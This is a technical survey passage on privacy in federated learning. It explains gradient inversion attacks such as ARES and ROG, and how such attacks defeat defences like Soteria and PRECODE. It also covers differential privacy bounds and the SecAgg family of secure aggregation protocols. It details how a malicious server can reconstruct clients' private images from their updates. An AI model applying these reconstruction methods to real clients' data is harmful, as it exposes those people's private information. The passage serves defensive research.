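The attack builds on the division of weight gradients by bias gradients described in the previous section, which recovers a fully connected layer's input from any neuron that only one example activates. In most image classifiers, convolutional layers come first, so the division gives the activations (the numbers those layers pass on) instead of the pixels. Earlier attacks usually inserted a fully connected layer at the front of the model to get around this. ARES works with the layers that are already there, in three steps:

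1. **Separate the images.** The server gives every neuron in the fully connected layer the same weights but a different bias. All the neurons compute the same weighted sum of the activations, and each one responds only if the sum exceeds its own threshold. Suppose three images give sums of 0.2, 1.4 and 2.7, and three neurons have thresholds of 0, 1 and 2. Only the image with the sum 2.7 activates the neuron with threshold 2.
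2. **Recover the activations.** The server divides that neuron's gradients to obtain the activations for the image. It then subtracts the neuron's gradients from those of the neuron with threshold 1, which leaves the image with the sum 1.4, and continues downwards. Images that fall between the same two thresholds stay mixed, so the server spaces the thresholds to make this unlikely.
3. **Turn activations into pixels.** The server has chosen random weights for the first convolutional layer, and weights that pass values straight through for the later ones. Each activation is therefore a known random mixture of pixels, except that the ReLU function in each layer has replaced negative numbers with zero. The server looks for a simple image that fits the activations.

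The last step works because a photograph can be described with few numbers. A discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files also use, writes an image as a mixture of wave patterns, and most of the coefficients α are close to zero. ARES solves

minimise over α: ‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(WΨα + b)‖

where h holds the activations, W and b are the weights and biases of the first layer, Ψ converts coefficients into pixels, and μ allows for the average effect of ReLU. The term ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, so it favours solutions with few large ones. For images, the server needs no examples of the client's kind of data.

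Gong and colleagues tested the ARES attack on a network with two convolutional layers followed by 1,024 neurons, and on another with only fully connected layers. On ImageNet, without any defence, the attack on the convolutional network averaged a PSNR of 105 decibels for batches of 32 and 42 decibels for batches of 256. None of seven earlier attacks exceeded 20 decibels. ARES also recovered text and recorded speech.

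The team then applied quantisation, sparsification and Laplace noise to the updates for batches of 32 ImageNet photographs. Reconstructions worsened as the client used fewer bits or kept fewer entries, but ARES beat the strongest earlier attack, Robbing the Fed, throughout. On the convolutional network, its PSNR was 5 times that of Robbing the Fed under quantisation, 3 times under sparsification and 2.5 times under noise. On the fully connected network, the ratios were only 1.12 to 1.35. PSNR is measured in decibels, which are logarithmic, so it is hard to tell from these ratios how recognisable the images were.

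With noise added at a privacy parameter ε of 10 (a smaller ε means more noise), the PSNR was about 20 decibels, which means a typical pixel was off by about a tenth of the full brightness range. The noise removed most of the attack's precision, but Badiya and colleagues could identify individual people in faces reconstructed at 19.5 decibels. Lowering ε greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

Two further tests of ARES were closer to real deployments. In the first, clients trained with standard federated averaging on batches of 8 skin-lesion photographs, and the server estimated a gradient by dividing the update by the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. On the convolutional network, ARES's PSNR was twice that of Robbing the Fed. In the second, ten clients used secure aggregation, and the server sent each one a model with different weights so that their gradients would not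 mix in the sum. ARES reached a PSNR of 53.7 decibels for 320 images in total.

A client could check for the altered weights, because a fully connected layer in which every neuron has the same weights is very unusual. Gong and colleagues tested five defences, none of which involves inspecting the model, and left networks that do not combine a fully connected layer with ReLU to future work.

### Why surviving one attack guarantees little

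An attack may fail for reasons other than the compression. Valadi and colleagues found that several modern image models resist gradient matching even without compression. Any quantiser would look effective when tested on such a model, so a fair test must first show that the attack works on uncompressed updates. It must then let the attacker adjust to the compression, because that adjustment alone accounted for the gap between 12.9 and 36.1 decibels in the MNIST experiment.

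The limits of attacks also change. DLG worked only for batches of up to 8 images and resolutions up to 64 by 64, and Zhu and colleagues suggested larger batches and images as further defences. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi now recover more than 90% of batches of several hundred images when the server controls the weights.

Compression guarantees a limit on what any attacker can learn from an update, because a message can't carry more information than its length allows. But this limit is loose in practice. An update with 3 bits for each of a million weights contains 3 million bits. The 16 photographs that Yue and colleagues reconstructed take up about 6.3 million bits uncompressed, but photographs usually compress to a small fraction of their original size, so these would probably fit in the update.

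Differential privacy gives a stronger kind of guarantee, but it requires randomness, and the uniform quantiser, signSGD and top-k are deterministic. With these methods, if adding one person's record changes the compressed update, a server that knows the rest of the data can tell with certainty whether the record was included. QSGD is random, but it always sends zero as zero. In the language models that McMahan and colleagues described, only words that the user typed have non-zero gradient entries, so any non-zero entry that QSGD sends proves that the user typed the corresponding word.

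Researchers can add the missing randomness to the compressor. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) describes dp-sign, which sends one random bit per entry, and analyses its privacy leakage. The protection comes from the randomness. Client-side error feedback may weaken this protection, but the paper leaves the size of that effect to future work.

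## Perturbation: adding noise to updates

Adding noise to an update can guarantee privacy only if the noise is scaled to how much one person's data can change the message. Differential privacy is the standard way to calculate that scale. Many other defences distort the update, or the numbers inside the model, where their designers expect this to disrupt reconstruction of the training data. The evidence for these defences is mostly that the attacks their designers tried failed.

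### Soteria and PRECODE

Soteria changes the numbers that enter one fully connected layer. Call the client's image X and this list of numbers r. Soteria looks for an altered list r′ that would lead an attacker to a very different image X′:

maximise over r′: ‖X − X′‖, subject to ‖r − r′‖₀ ≤ ρ

The constraint lets r′ differ from r in at most ρ entries. Ren and Zhang describe the result as a mask on that layer's gradient. Soteria protects only one layer, so an attacker who knows about it can try to match the other layers' gradients instead.

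Yue and colleagues set Soteria to its strongest recommended level, a pruning rate of 80%, and ran ROG on the altered updates without needing to avoid the pruned layer. The search produced a noisy image, which the enhancement network then cleaned up.

PRECODE inserts a random block between two layers of the model. An encoder turns the first layer's output into a representation z, the block draws a random list b from a Gaussian distribution that depends on z, and a decoder turns b into input for the next layer. The random draw also affects the gradients of other layers, so an attacker cannot skip the block. But the server knows the model, including the block, so Yue and colleagues put the same block in the attacker's copy and matched its gradients along with those of the other layers. Against both defences, the reconstructions were close to the originals apart from some artefacts.

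Luo and colleagues also got past Soteria and PRECODE on MNIST, using attacks adapted to each defence. They point out that randomising each client's learning rate fails as a defence because it changes only the length of the update, and the *Inverting Gradients* attack uses only the direction.

A common way to beat a random defence is to average the attacker's own calculation over many random draws. Luo and colleagues explain that this does not work against noise added to the update. The noise averages to zero, so the attacker gets only the clean gradient it had already computed, while the client's message still contains one particular draw of the noise.

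Researchers continue to propose defences without such a basis. Itabashi, Sawada and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning via Dual Obfuscation*, set random gradient entries to zero and scramble blocks of the training images. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with five clients, zeroing 80% of the entries lowered accuracy only from 98.44% to 98.32%. Scrambling every block cut it to 51.36%. They tested one attack, APRIL, and state that the combination offers no absolute guarantee.

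Ren and Zhang try to avoid the loss of accuracy by adding noise only at right angles to the gradient. The message then has a fixed cosine similarity with the true gradient, so training still moves in a useful direction. However, the server can use this fixed similarity to test guesses about the client's data. Suppose the similarity is 0.1, and the server knows all of the client's data except one record, for which it has a few candidates. It can compute the gradient for each candidate and pick the one whose similarity with the message is exactly 0.1, which a wrong candidate would almost never match by chance. The bound that Ren and Zhang prove applies to an attacker who looks for an input that reproduces the noisy gradient, so it does not cover this test.

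In *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) hide part of the calculation instead. Each client sends the weights of a hypernetwork, which generates most of the weights of the client's model, and keeps the hypernetwork's input and the model's final layers private. This removes information that current attacks rely on, but the weights the clients send still depend on their data.

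### Clipping and Gaussian noise

Differential privacy compares what an observer might see with and without one person's contribution. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ only in that contribution. A random procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the output would have the same distribution with or without the person's contribution, so it would reveal nothing about them. With ε = 1, the contribution can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, and with ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times. The δ term allows a small probability that the limit fails.

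Suppose a server thinks there is an even chance that the client used a particular record. If δ = 0, seeing the output can raise that probability to at most 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, say that meaningful protection against this kind of inference requires ε of about 1 and δ no larger than one divided by the number of records.

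To meet the definition, the client first limits the length of each gradient g to a clipping bound C:

clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

Clipping leaves a gradient shorter than C as it is and shrinks a longer one to length C without changing its direction. The Gaussian mechanism then adds a separate random number to each entry, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to the most that one gradient can contribute. Without clipping, a single unusual record could produce a gradient large enough to stand out from any fixed amount of noise.

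The table applies this to the example gradient from the previous section, with C = 0.5 and σ = 1. The noise is one possible draw.

| Step | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.8, −0.3, 0.05, −0.6) | 1.05 |
| After clipping | (0.38, −0.14, 0.02, −0.29) | 0.50 |
| Noise | (0.31, −0.62, 0.18, 0.44) | 0.84 |
| Message | (0.69, −0.76, 0.20, 0.15) | 1.06 |

The last entry has changed sign, and the message's cosine similarity to the gradient is 0.63. In a model with a million weights, the same settings produce noise of length about 500, while the clipped gradient still has length 0.5. The similarity is about 0.001, no better than a random direction would give.

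Training can work with such noisy messages because it combines many records. In DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, each step clips the gradient of every record in the batch, sums the results and adds noise once to the total. With 100 records and the settings above, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.005 per entry.

Each step reveals a little more. If a step includes each record with probability q, then after T steps the total is roughly

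ε ≈ q √(T log(1/δ)) / σ

With q = 0.01, T = 1,000, δ = 0.00001 and σ = 1, this gives an ε of about 1.1. Taking four times as many steps or adding half as much noise would double ε. Real systems use more exact calculations, but the formula shows why training for longer, or on fewer records, requires more noise to keep ε the same.

### Records, people and clients

The protection a given ε provides depends on how the system defines neighbouring datasets. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) uses record-level privacy, where neighbouring datasets differ in one training example. Client-level privacy protects everything a client holds, so the client has to clip its whole update and add noise to it.

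Record-level privacy is a natural choice for a hospital, where one record may correspond to one patient. On a phone, it protects each message separately, but the owner may have contributed hundreds. If 20 of those messages reveal the same secret, a record-level ε of 1 (with δ = 0) guarantees only an ε of 20 for the 20 messages together.

Client-level privacy also depends on the number of clients. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) used clinical data from hospital care units, with five clients in each round. With so few clients, random selection added almost nothing to client-level privacy, and the benchmark puts the resulting ε at 100,000 to 1,000,000. Record-level privacy gave ε values in the range practitioners consider meaningful, because each client could sample from hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of rows. Sampling helps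 because it makes each record less likely to affect a given step, as *Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) explains.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after receiving the updates, the finished model can satisfy differential privacy, but the server has already seen the original updates. To protect the updates from the server, clients must add the noise before sending them.

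### How ROG fared against FedCDP

In FedCDP, the client clips each training example's gradient layer by layer and adds Gaussian noise to it. *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* (2021) introduced the method as a defence against gradient inversion and reported that it resisted leakage better than conventional federated differential privacy on five datasets.

Yue and colleagues tested this with ROG, using the clipping bound of 4 that FedCDP's designers had chosen. They tried five noise levels over a range of signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to −20 decibels, where the ratio is the power of the clipped gradient divided by that of the noise. At 0 decibels the two are equal, and at −20 decibels the noise has 100 times the power, or ten times the length.

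At 0 decibels, most of the structure of the photographs was still visible. The images deteriorated gradually as the noise increased, with no clear point at which the attack began to fail, and some structure remained visible even at −20 decibels. To measure the cost, the team trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with 100 clients, 10 of them taking part in each round, and the image classes spread unevenly among them. At −20 decibels, accuracy had fallen severely. (The team avoided ImageNet for this test because ROG's enhancement network had already learned from it.)

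The weaker *Inverting Gradients* attack made FedCDP, Soteria and PRECODE all look effective, but it also failed on undefended updates. ROG's success against FedCDP is limited evidence against differential privacy itself, because a signal-to-noise ratio does not determine ε.

By a rough calculation, the noise that ruined accuracy may have provided very little formal protection. Noise at −20 decibels is ten times as long as the clipped gradient, whose length is at most C. In a layer with 10,000 weights, noise with σ = 1 would be at least 100 times as long as the gradient, so −20 decibels corresponds to a σ of 0.1 or less. One example's gradient with that much noise has an ε of about 90 when δ is 0.00001. Summing a batch of 16 such gradients, each with its own noise, lowers ε to about 13 for a single step. Later steps and other layers add to the total, and larger layers need a smaller σ for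 the same ratio.

### What a small epsilon rules out

Yue and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not imply protection against reconstruction. Hayes and colleagues argue that it does, because anyone who could reconstruct a record would know that it was used, so making it harder to find out whether a record was used also makes it harder to reconstruct. They disagree largely because they count different things as reconstruction.

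Yue and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model inversion attack worked equally well whatever the privacy setting. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, point out that such attacks often recover the features shared by records with the same label, without reconstructing any single record. If the label is "dog", the result is a typical dog. In a face-recognition system each label is a person, so the typical image may show that person's face. Record-level privacy does not prevent this, because removing one photograph leaves the person's other photographs in the training data.

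A visible outline is similarly ambiguous. If the server knows that a photograph shows a dog, it can draw a plausible dog without seeing the update. The outline is a breach only if it reveals something about that photograph that the server could not otherwise have guessed. Yue and colleagues' image scores show how much the answer depends on the measure. They compared images by the tags a separate classifier assigned, where 1 means identical tags. ROG's reconstruction of a robin scored 0.25, the same as the average for an unrelated photograph from the same class. On LPIPS, where lower is better, the reconstruction scored 0.30, against 0.63 for the unrelated photograph, so it clearly contained information about the original that the tags missed.

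Balle and colleagues treat the choice of measure as a policy question. If a reconstruction makes a car's number plate readable, it has breached privacy even if the background is wrong. They define the risk as the probability that an attacker gets close enough to the target, by whatever measure the application needs. Let κ be the best chance of doing this before seeing the output. With δ = 0, the chance afterwards is at most

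κ × e^ε

This holds for any attack, even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. It also covers any image enhancement, because processing a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee. The table gives the limit for an attacker who has narrowed the target down to a list of equally likely candidates, such as the 10,000 possibilities for a number plate with four unknown digits.

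| ε | 10 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 10 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.027% | 0.000027% |
| 4 | No limit | 0.55% | 0.00055% |
| 10 | No limit | No limit | 0.22% |

With ε = 1, the update hardly helps an attacker identify the plate. An outline that matched a client's photograph in unexpected detail would be very unlikely, so seeing such outlines regularly would suggest that the real ε was much larger or that the implementation had a mistake. The table also shows that a moderately large ε can still stop an attacker who knows very little beforehand.

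The formula is often pessimistic for DP-SGD. Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter bound directly from the noise and sampling, and designed an attack that nearly reaches it. With ten candidates, ε = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 100 training steps, an attacker's chance of picking the right one was at most 20% if each step used 1% of the data, and at most 35% if it used 99%. Their attack succeeded 15% and 32% of the time, compared with 10% for blind guessing. Two systems can therefore have the same ε but differ in how well they resist reconstruction. *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) explains this difference and gives bounds that are easier to compute.

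Bounds that assume a less informed attacker need more care. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a bound on measures such as PSNR that holds only for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the data. Such a bound would not cover ROG, because its enhancement network was trained on ImageNet, which is a form of prior knowledge.

### Why a large epsilon promises little

*Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning* (2025) compares three kinds of noise at ε values between 100 and 200. Laplace noise gave the best accuracy throughout. Even at the lowest of these values, e^ε is about 10^43, so the reconstruction bound does not limit an attacker choosing among any realistic number of candidates. Such a system is still differentially private, but at these values of ε that is almost no evidence of how well it protects the data.

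Some attacks do fail at these levels. Hayes and colleagues gave a gradient-matching attack every noisy gradient from training and all the records but one. It began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. However, this attack used no prior knowledge of what the image might show, such as a list of candidates. Their stronger attack used such knowledge and came close to the theoretical limit in every setting they tested on CIFAR-10. ARES, which controls the model's weights, still reached a PSNR of about 20 decibels at ε = 10.

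An operator might reasonably accept a larger ε if membership is public and only the content is secret. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a social network, where everyone can see who belongs but not their private photographs. Because ε alone is not enough, the operator would then have to calculate the reconstruction bound for the actual noise, sampling rate and number of steps, and justify an assumption about what attackers already know.

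Yue and colleagues are therefore right to warn against assuming that noise makes an update private. Their results do not show that the guarantee fails at a small ε, but they do raise the harder practical question of whether a model remains useful with that much noise.

### Accuracy at a meaningful epsilon

Ren and Zhang show why noise can do lasting damage. As training approaches the best weights, the gradient becomes smaller but the noise does not. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a fixed learning rate η, they bound the remaining gap in the loss by

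η l C² σ² / (2c)

where l and c describe how sharply the loss curves. Halving the clipping bound cuts this limit to a quarter, although a very small bound also discards useful differences between gradients. Further training does not remove the gap unless the learning rate or the noise also falls.

Hayes and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy under favourable conditions, using DP-SGD to adapt only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained image classifier to CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 93.91% without privacy to 91.27% at ε = 100 and 89.09% at ε = 10, then to 61.88% at ε = 1, where the guarantee becomes strong. The models were trained in one place, so these figures do not reflect the extra noise that separate clients need to protect themselves from the server.

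Recent federated results also show a loss in performance, though its size varies by task. In *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025), a model that identified people with hypertension became less accurate as ε fell. Scores for people without hypertension fell more, so overall accuracy understated the harm to that group. The paper cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that treats an ε of 1 or less as strong privacy. According to the mortality benchmark, record-level noise caused a smaller loss than client-level noise would, but a single performance measure can hide that loss.

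An ε below 1 is possible. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) reports 81.85% accuracy at an ε of 0.3374 with the data divided among three clients. Accuracy fell and ε rose with five and then ten clients, because each client had fewer records and each record had more influence. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) found that, for client-level privacy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the noise also had less effect as each client held more data. A few large hospitals can therefore hide individual records more easily than many small clinics, though client-level privacy also benefits from having many clients to average over.

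Much of the loss arises because each client has to protect its message on its own. If a sum over 100 clients needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, each client could add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05, because summing independent noise from 100 clients makes the standard deviation ten times larger. Each message would then be poorly protected, so this works only if the server can read the sum but not the separate updates.

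## Masks that cancel: secure aggregation with one server

Secure aggregation, which lets a server learn only the sum of the clients' updates, is older than federated learning. Mansouri and colleagues trace the term to work on wireless sensor networks around 2003 and count 37 cryptographic schemes for federated learning. Many of these build on a single-server protocol now known as SecAgg, which Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Each client adds random numbers, called masks, to its update, and the masks cancel when the server adds the updates.

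### Pairwise masks

Every pair of clients agrees on a random number as a mask. The lower-numbered client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. For example, the three clients hold the values 5, 7 and 2 and work modulo 32. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 11, clients 1 and 3 share 20, and clients 2 and 3 share 9.

| Client | Value | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
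| 1 | 5 | 5 + 11 + 20 = 36 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 11 + 9 = 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 − 20 − 9 = −27 | 5 |

The server adds 4, 5 and 5 and gets 14, the correct sum. It can't recover the individual values, because any three values that add up to 14 could have produced the same messages. For example, if the clients had held 1, 4 and 9, the masks 11, 24 and 12 would also have given 4, 5 and 5.

A real update needs a separate mask for every entry. With a million weights and 1,000 clients, each client would have to exchange 999 lists of a million random numbers. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on one short random seed, and both expand it with a pseudorandom generator (PRG), an algorithm that always turns the same seed into the same long list of numbers. The list looks random to anyone without the seed.

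Phones usually can't contact each other directly, so they use Diffie-Hellman key agreement to agree on seeds through the server without revealing them to it. Suppose everyone knows the base 5 and the modulus 23. Client 1 picks the secret 6 and publishes 5⁶ mod 23 = 8. Client 2 picks 7 and publishes 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. Client 1 then computes 17⁶ mod 23 and client 2 computes 8⁷ mod 23, and both get 12. The server receives only 8 and 17. To get 12 it would have to find one of the secret exponents, which is easy with a modulus of 23 but infeasible at the sizes real systems use.

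### Recovering from a dropout

Phones often lose their connection partway through a round. If client 3 disappears before sending its message, the server has 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 12, because the masks 20 and 9 no longer cancel. The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for those masks, but they might drop out before answering, and the server would then need the masks of the newly missing clients too.

SecAgg prepares for this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a number into n shares so that any t of them recover it and fewer than t reveal nothing. For t = 2, a client hides its secret as the point where a random straight line crosses x = 0. Client 1 could hide its secret 6 by picking a random slope, say 15, and working modulo 37:

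f(x) = 6 + 15x mod 37

The shares for the three clients are f(1) = 21, f(2) = 36 and f(3) = 14. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. Those of clients 1 and 2, for example, give 2 × 21 − 36 = 6. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line through that share. A larger t requires a polynomial of degree t − 1, which has more random coefficients. The modulus must be prime because the general recovery formula involves division.

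Each client splits its Diffie-Hellman secret in this way before anyone sends an update. When client 3 drops out, the server reconstructs client 3's secret from t shares, combines it with the other clients' public keys, and regenerates the masks 20 and 9. Subtracting both masks from the masked total of 9 gives −20, which is 12 modulo 32, the sum of the two remaining clients' values.

### Why one mask is not enough

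Client 3 may only have been slow. If its message, 5, arrives after the server has recovered the masks 20 and 9, the server can compute 5 + 20 + 9 = 34, which is 2 modulo 32, client 3's private value. A semi-honest server could receive this message by accident, and a malicious one could falsely claim that client 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore gave each client a second, personal mask, which it expands from a random seed of its own. Writing xₖ for the client's encoded update, bₖ for its personal seed and sₖⱼ for the seed it shares with client j, client k sends

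yₖ = xₖ + PRG(bₖ) + Σ PRG(sₖⱼ) over j > k − Σ PRG(sₖⱼ) over j < k (mod R)

The client also splits its personal seed into Shamir shares. After the deadline, the server asks the remaining clients for shares of each client's personal seed if that client's update arrived, or shares of its Diffie-Hellman secret if it did not. An honest client never releases both kinds of share for the same client.

Suppose the personal masks are 24, 14 and 21, so the three messages become 28, 19 and 26. The server can recover the right sum in either case:

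- If all three arrive, the total is 73, or 9 modulo 32. Subtracting the personal masks, which add up to 59, gives −50, or 14.
- If client 3 misses the deadline, the total is 47, or 15. Subtracting the personal masks of clients 1 and 2 gives −23, or 9, and subtracting client 3's pairwise masks gives 12 as before.

If client 3's message then arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks and get 23. This is 2 + 21, and the server can't obtain the 21.

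### The whole protocol

Each round of training involves the following interactions between the server and the clients:

1. **Keys.** Each client sends the server two public keys, one for agreeing on masks and one for encrypting messages to other clients. The server passes them on.
2. **Shares.** Each client splits its personal seed and its Diffie-Hellman secret into shares, encrypts one of each for every other client, and sends them through the server.
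3. **Masked updates.** Each client sends its update with all its masks added.
4. **Consistency check.** The server announces whose updates arrived. The clients sign this list, and the server forwards the signatures so that they can check that everyone signed the same one. The semi-honest version skips this step.
5. **Unmasking.** The remaining clients send the shares the server needs, and the server removes the masks.

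The consistency check stops a malicious server from collecting both kinds of share by telling half the clients that client 3 survived and the other half that it dropped out. The check requires the threshold t to be more than half of n, so that any two groups of t clients have a member in common, and an honest member won't sign two different lists. Clients colluding with the server will sign anything, so if there are c of them the condition becomes 2t > n + c. With 1,000 clients, t = 667 allows for 333 colluding clients or 333 dropouts, and any sum the server learns includes updates from at least 334 honest clients.

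A malicious server could also invent all the other clients and hold their keys itself. To rule this out, clients need either a trusted directory of public keys or a server that behaves honestly during the key exchange.

### Bandwidth and running time

For n clients and an update with m entries, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client sends and receives

2n·a_K + (5n − 4)·a_S + m⌈log₂ R⌉ bits

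where a_K and a_S are the sizes of a public key and a share, both 256 bits in their examples. The last term is the masked update. For 16-bit entries, 1,024 clients and about a million weights, this comes to 1.73 times the size of the unprotected update. Most of the increase comes from the 26 bits per entry that the sum requires. Keys and shares add only about 0.11 to the ratio.

With 16,384 clients, the ratio rises to 3.62 because the keys and shares take up nearly as much space as the update. For a model with 16 times as many weights, it falls to 1.98.

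The computation grows faster. A client's work grows as n² + mn, and the server's grows as mn² in the worst case, when many clients drop out. The server has to regenerate one personal mask for each client that stays and, for each client that drops out, one pairwise mask for every remaining client. If d clients drop out, the total is (n − d)(d + 1) masks. With 500 clients, the server regenerates 500 masks if nobody drops out and 22,950 if 50 do.

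The table gives the processor time in seconds for updates with 100,000 entries.

| Clients | One client | Server, no dropouts | Server, 10% drop out | Server, 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 62 | 143 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 181 | 414 |

Bonawitz and colleagues measured these times on a single thread of a workstation and assumed that clients drop out at the worst moment, after sharing their secrets but before sending their updates. Expanding seeds took nearly all the time, and a server could spread that work over many processors. In a test between separate data centres, with hardly any dropouts, a sum over 1,000 clients took 28 seconds, including network delays.

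### SecAgg+ and sparse graphs

With 1,000 clients, SecAgg needs 499,500 pairwise seeds. In 2020, Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues showed in *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* that far fewer are enough. Their protocol, SecAgg+, uses a random graph to give each client a small set of neighbours, which grows only logarithmically with the number of clients. Each client agrees on masks with its neighbours and gives Shamir shares only to them, so the server has much less to regenerate after a dropout.

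The graph of clients that share masks must stay connected. If clients 1 and 2 shared masks only with each other, and clients 3 and 4 did the same, the masks would cancel within each pair and the server would learn each pair's sum. A client also has no protection if all its neighbours collude with the server. Random graphs make both cases very unlikely if each client has enough neighbours, but the guarantee still allows a tiny chance of failure that SecAgg's complete graph avoids.

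In the semi-honest setting, SecAgg+ can handle a billion clients with the same per-client overhead as SecAgg with a thousand. Bell and colleagues also give an example with 10,000 clients in which the server is corrupt, up to 5% of clients are corrupt and another 5% drop out. Each client communicates with only 3% of the others, and except with a tiny probability, its update is still summed with at least 5,000 others.

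*Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023) points out a weakness in the version for malicious servers. If a fifth of 5,000 clients are corrupt and a fifth drop out, the attacker can learn the sums of two separate subsets instead of one overall total.

### Fewer interactions

SecAgg+ still requires up to six interactions per round, and the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. Three of these interactions only set up keys, neighbours and shares. Clients can't reuse this setup in the next round. If client 3 drops out in round 1, the server recovers its pairwise seeds. If client 3 then takes part in round 2 with the same seeds, the server also recovers its personal mask and can read its update.

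Flamingo removes the repeated setup by deriving fresh seeds from a long-term secret. Each pair of clients computes this secret once from public keys in a directory, and combines it with the round number to get that round's seed. Clients encrypt these pairwise seeds and attach them to their masked updates. A small random group of clients, called decryptors, jointly holds the decryption key, which no member can use alone. The decryptors help the server recover the personal seed of each client whose update arrived. They also decrypt that round's pairwise seeds for each client that dropped out, using the copies its neighbours sent. The server never sees a long-term secret, so the seeds it recovers in one round do not help it unmask updates in the next.

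This leaves three interactions, and only the first involves all the selected clients, so everyone except the decryptors can then disconnect. On a simulated network, Ma and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten characters in about 40 minutes with Flamingo, compared with 3.5 hours for SecAgg+ at the same accuracy. Flamingo was faster because it involved less waiting, although it needed more computation. For a sum over 1,000 clients, an ordinary client's masking step took 0.22 seconds of processor time, compared with 0.02 seconds for SecAgg+. Flamingo also needs a trusted source of randomness and requires that fewer than a third of the decryptors be corrupt or missing.

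Li, Lin and colleagues developed another reusable setup, LERNA, for cases where the same clients take part repeatedly. It needs two interactions per sum when the server is semi-honest.

One-shot protocols need only one message from each contributing client. In *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), clients can report without waiting for each other. In One-shot Private Aggregation (OPA), each client sends its masked update to the server and shares of its masking key to a committee of clients. The committee adds up the shares, and the server uses the combined key to remove all the masks at once.

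This works because the masks add up the same way their keys do. Suppose each mask is the client's key times 7, modulo 32. Keys of 3, 10 and 4 give masks of 21, 6 and 28, which add up to 23 modulo 32. The keys add up to 17, and 17 × 7 is also 23 modulo 32. In this toy version anyone who learned a mask could work out the key, so OPA uses much larger keys and rounds the products. According to *DisAgg*, this heavier cryptography makes the overhead for clients and the server grow with both model size and committee size. DisAgg avoids the masks by having clients split the update itself among a committee, whose members add up the pieces they receive and return only the totals.

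Some designs change the assumptions instead. *ACCESS-FL* (Nazemi, Mandalari and colleagues, 2024) targets stable networks, such as hospitals or banks, with a semi-honest server. Each client shares masks with only two others, whose identities the server does not know, and uses no personal masks or Shamir shares. This keeps overhead low, but the two partners can collude to expose a client's update to the server, and a dropout requires extra communication.

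*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) instead describes a scheme whose privacy does not depend on an attacker's computing power. Each client masks its update with a truly random key and splits the key among the other clients using Shamir's method and a related method that needs less communication. Up to T colluding clients learn nothing from their shares.

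### Use on Android phones

The best-documented deployments are Google's, and the accounts come from its own staff. Google's *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (2021) describes secure aggregation for Smart Text Selection, the Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select. Hartmann and Kairouz report in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (2023) that larger rounds became possible with an improved protocol, in which each phone's work grows only logarithmically with the number of clients. The system aggregates performance statistics the same way as updates, so the server can't read either for an individual phone.

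These phones add noise before masking, yet a modulus of only 12 bits per weight was enough to match the accuracy of models trained with noise added by the server. The formal privacy guarantee is weak, with an ε in the hundreds, but in Google's tests the noise more than halved how much the models memorised.

Google has used secure aggregation more selectively for Gboard. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports using it to train models with about 1,000 to 3 million parameters. The smallest, which decides when to correct a word during typing, went into production for English users with no noticeable change in quality.

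In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than twenty language models with differential privacy, but only two of them, for US English and for Spanish in Spain, also used secure aggregation. Those two performed about as well as the versions without it. The US English model needed 1,360 rounds instead of 2,800, probably because more phones took part in each round, but they still found training with secure aggregation "notably slower". They needed at least 6,500 phones per round for strong differential privacy, and it is hard to coordinate that many through several interactions.

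Xu and colleagues also explain how the phones kept the modulus small. Each phone clips and scales its update, then applies a random rotation, which spreads an unusually large entry across all the others. The entries then fit into a narrower range, so the phone can round them to integers with fewer bits. The server reverses the rotation after it has the sum.

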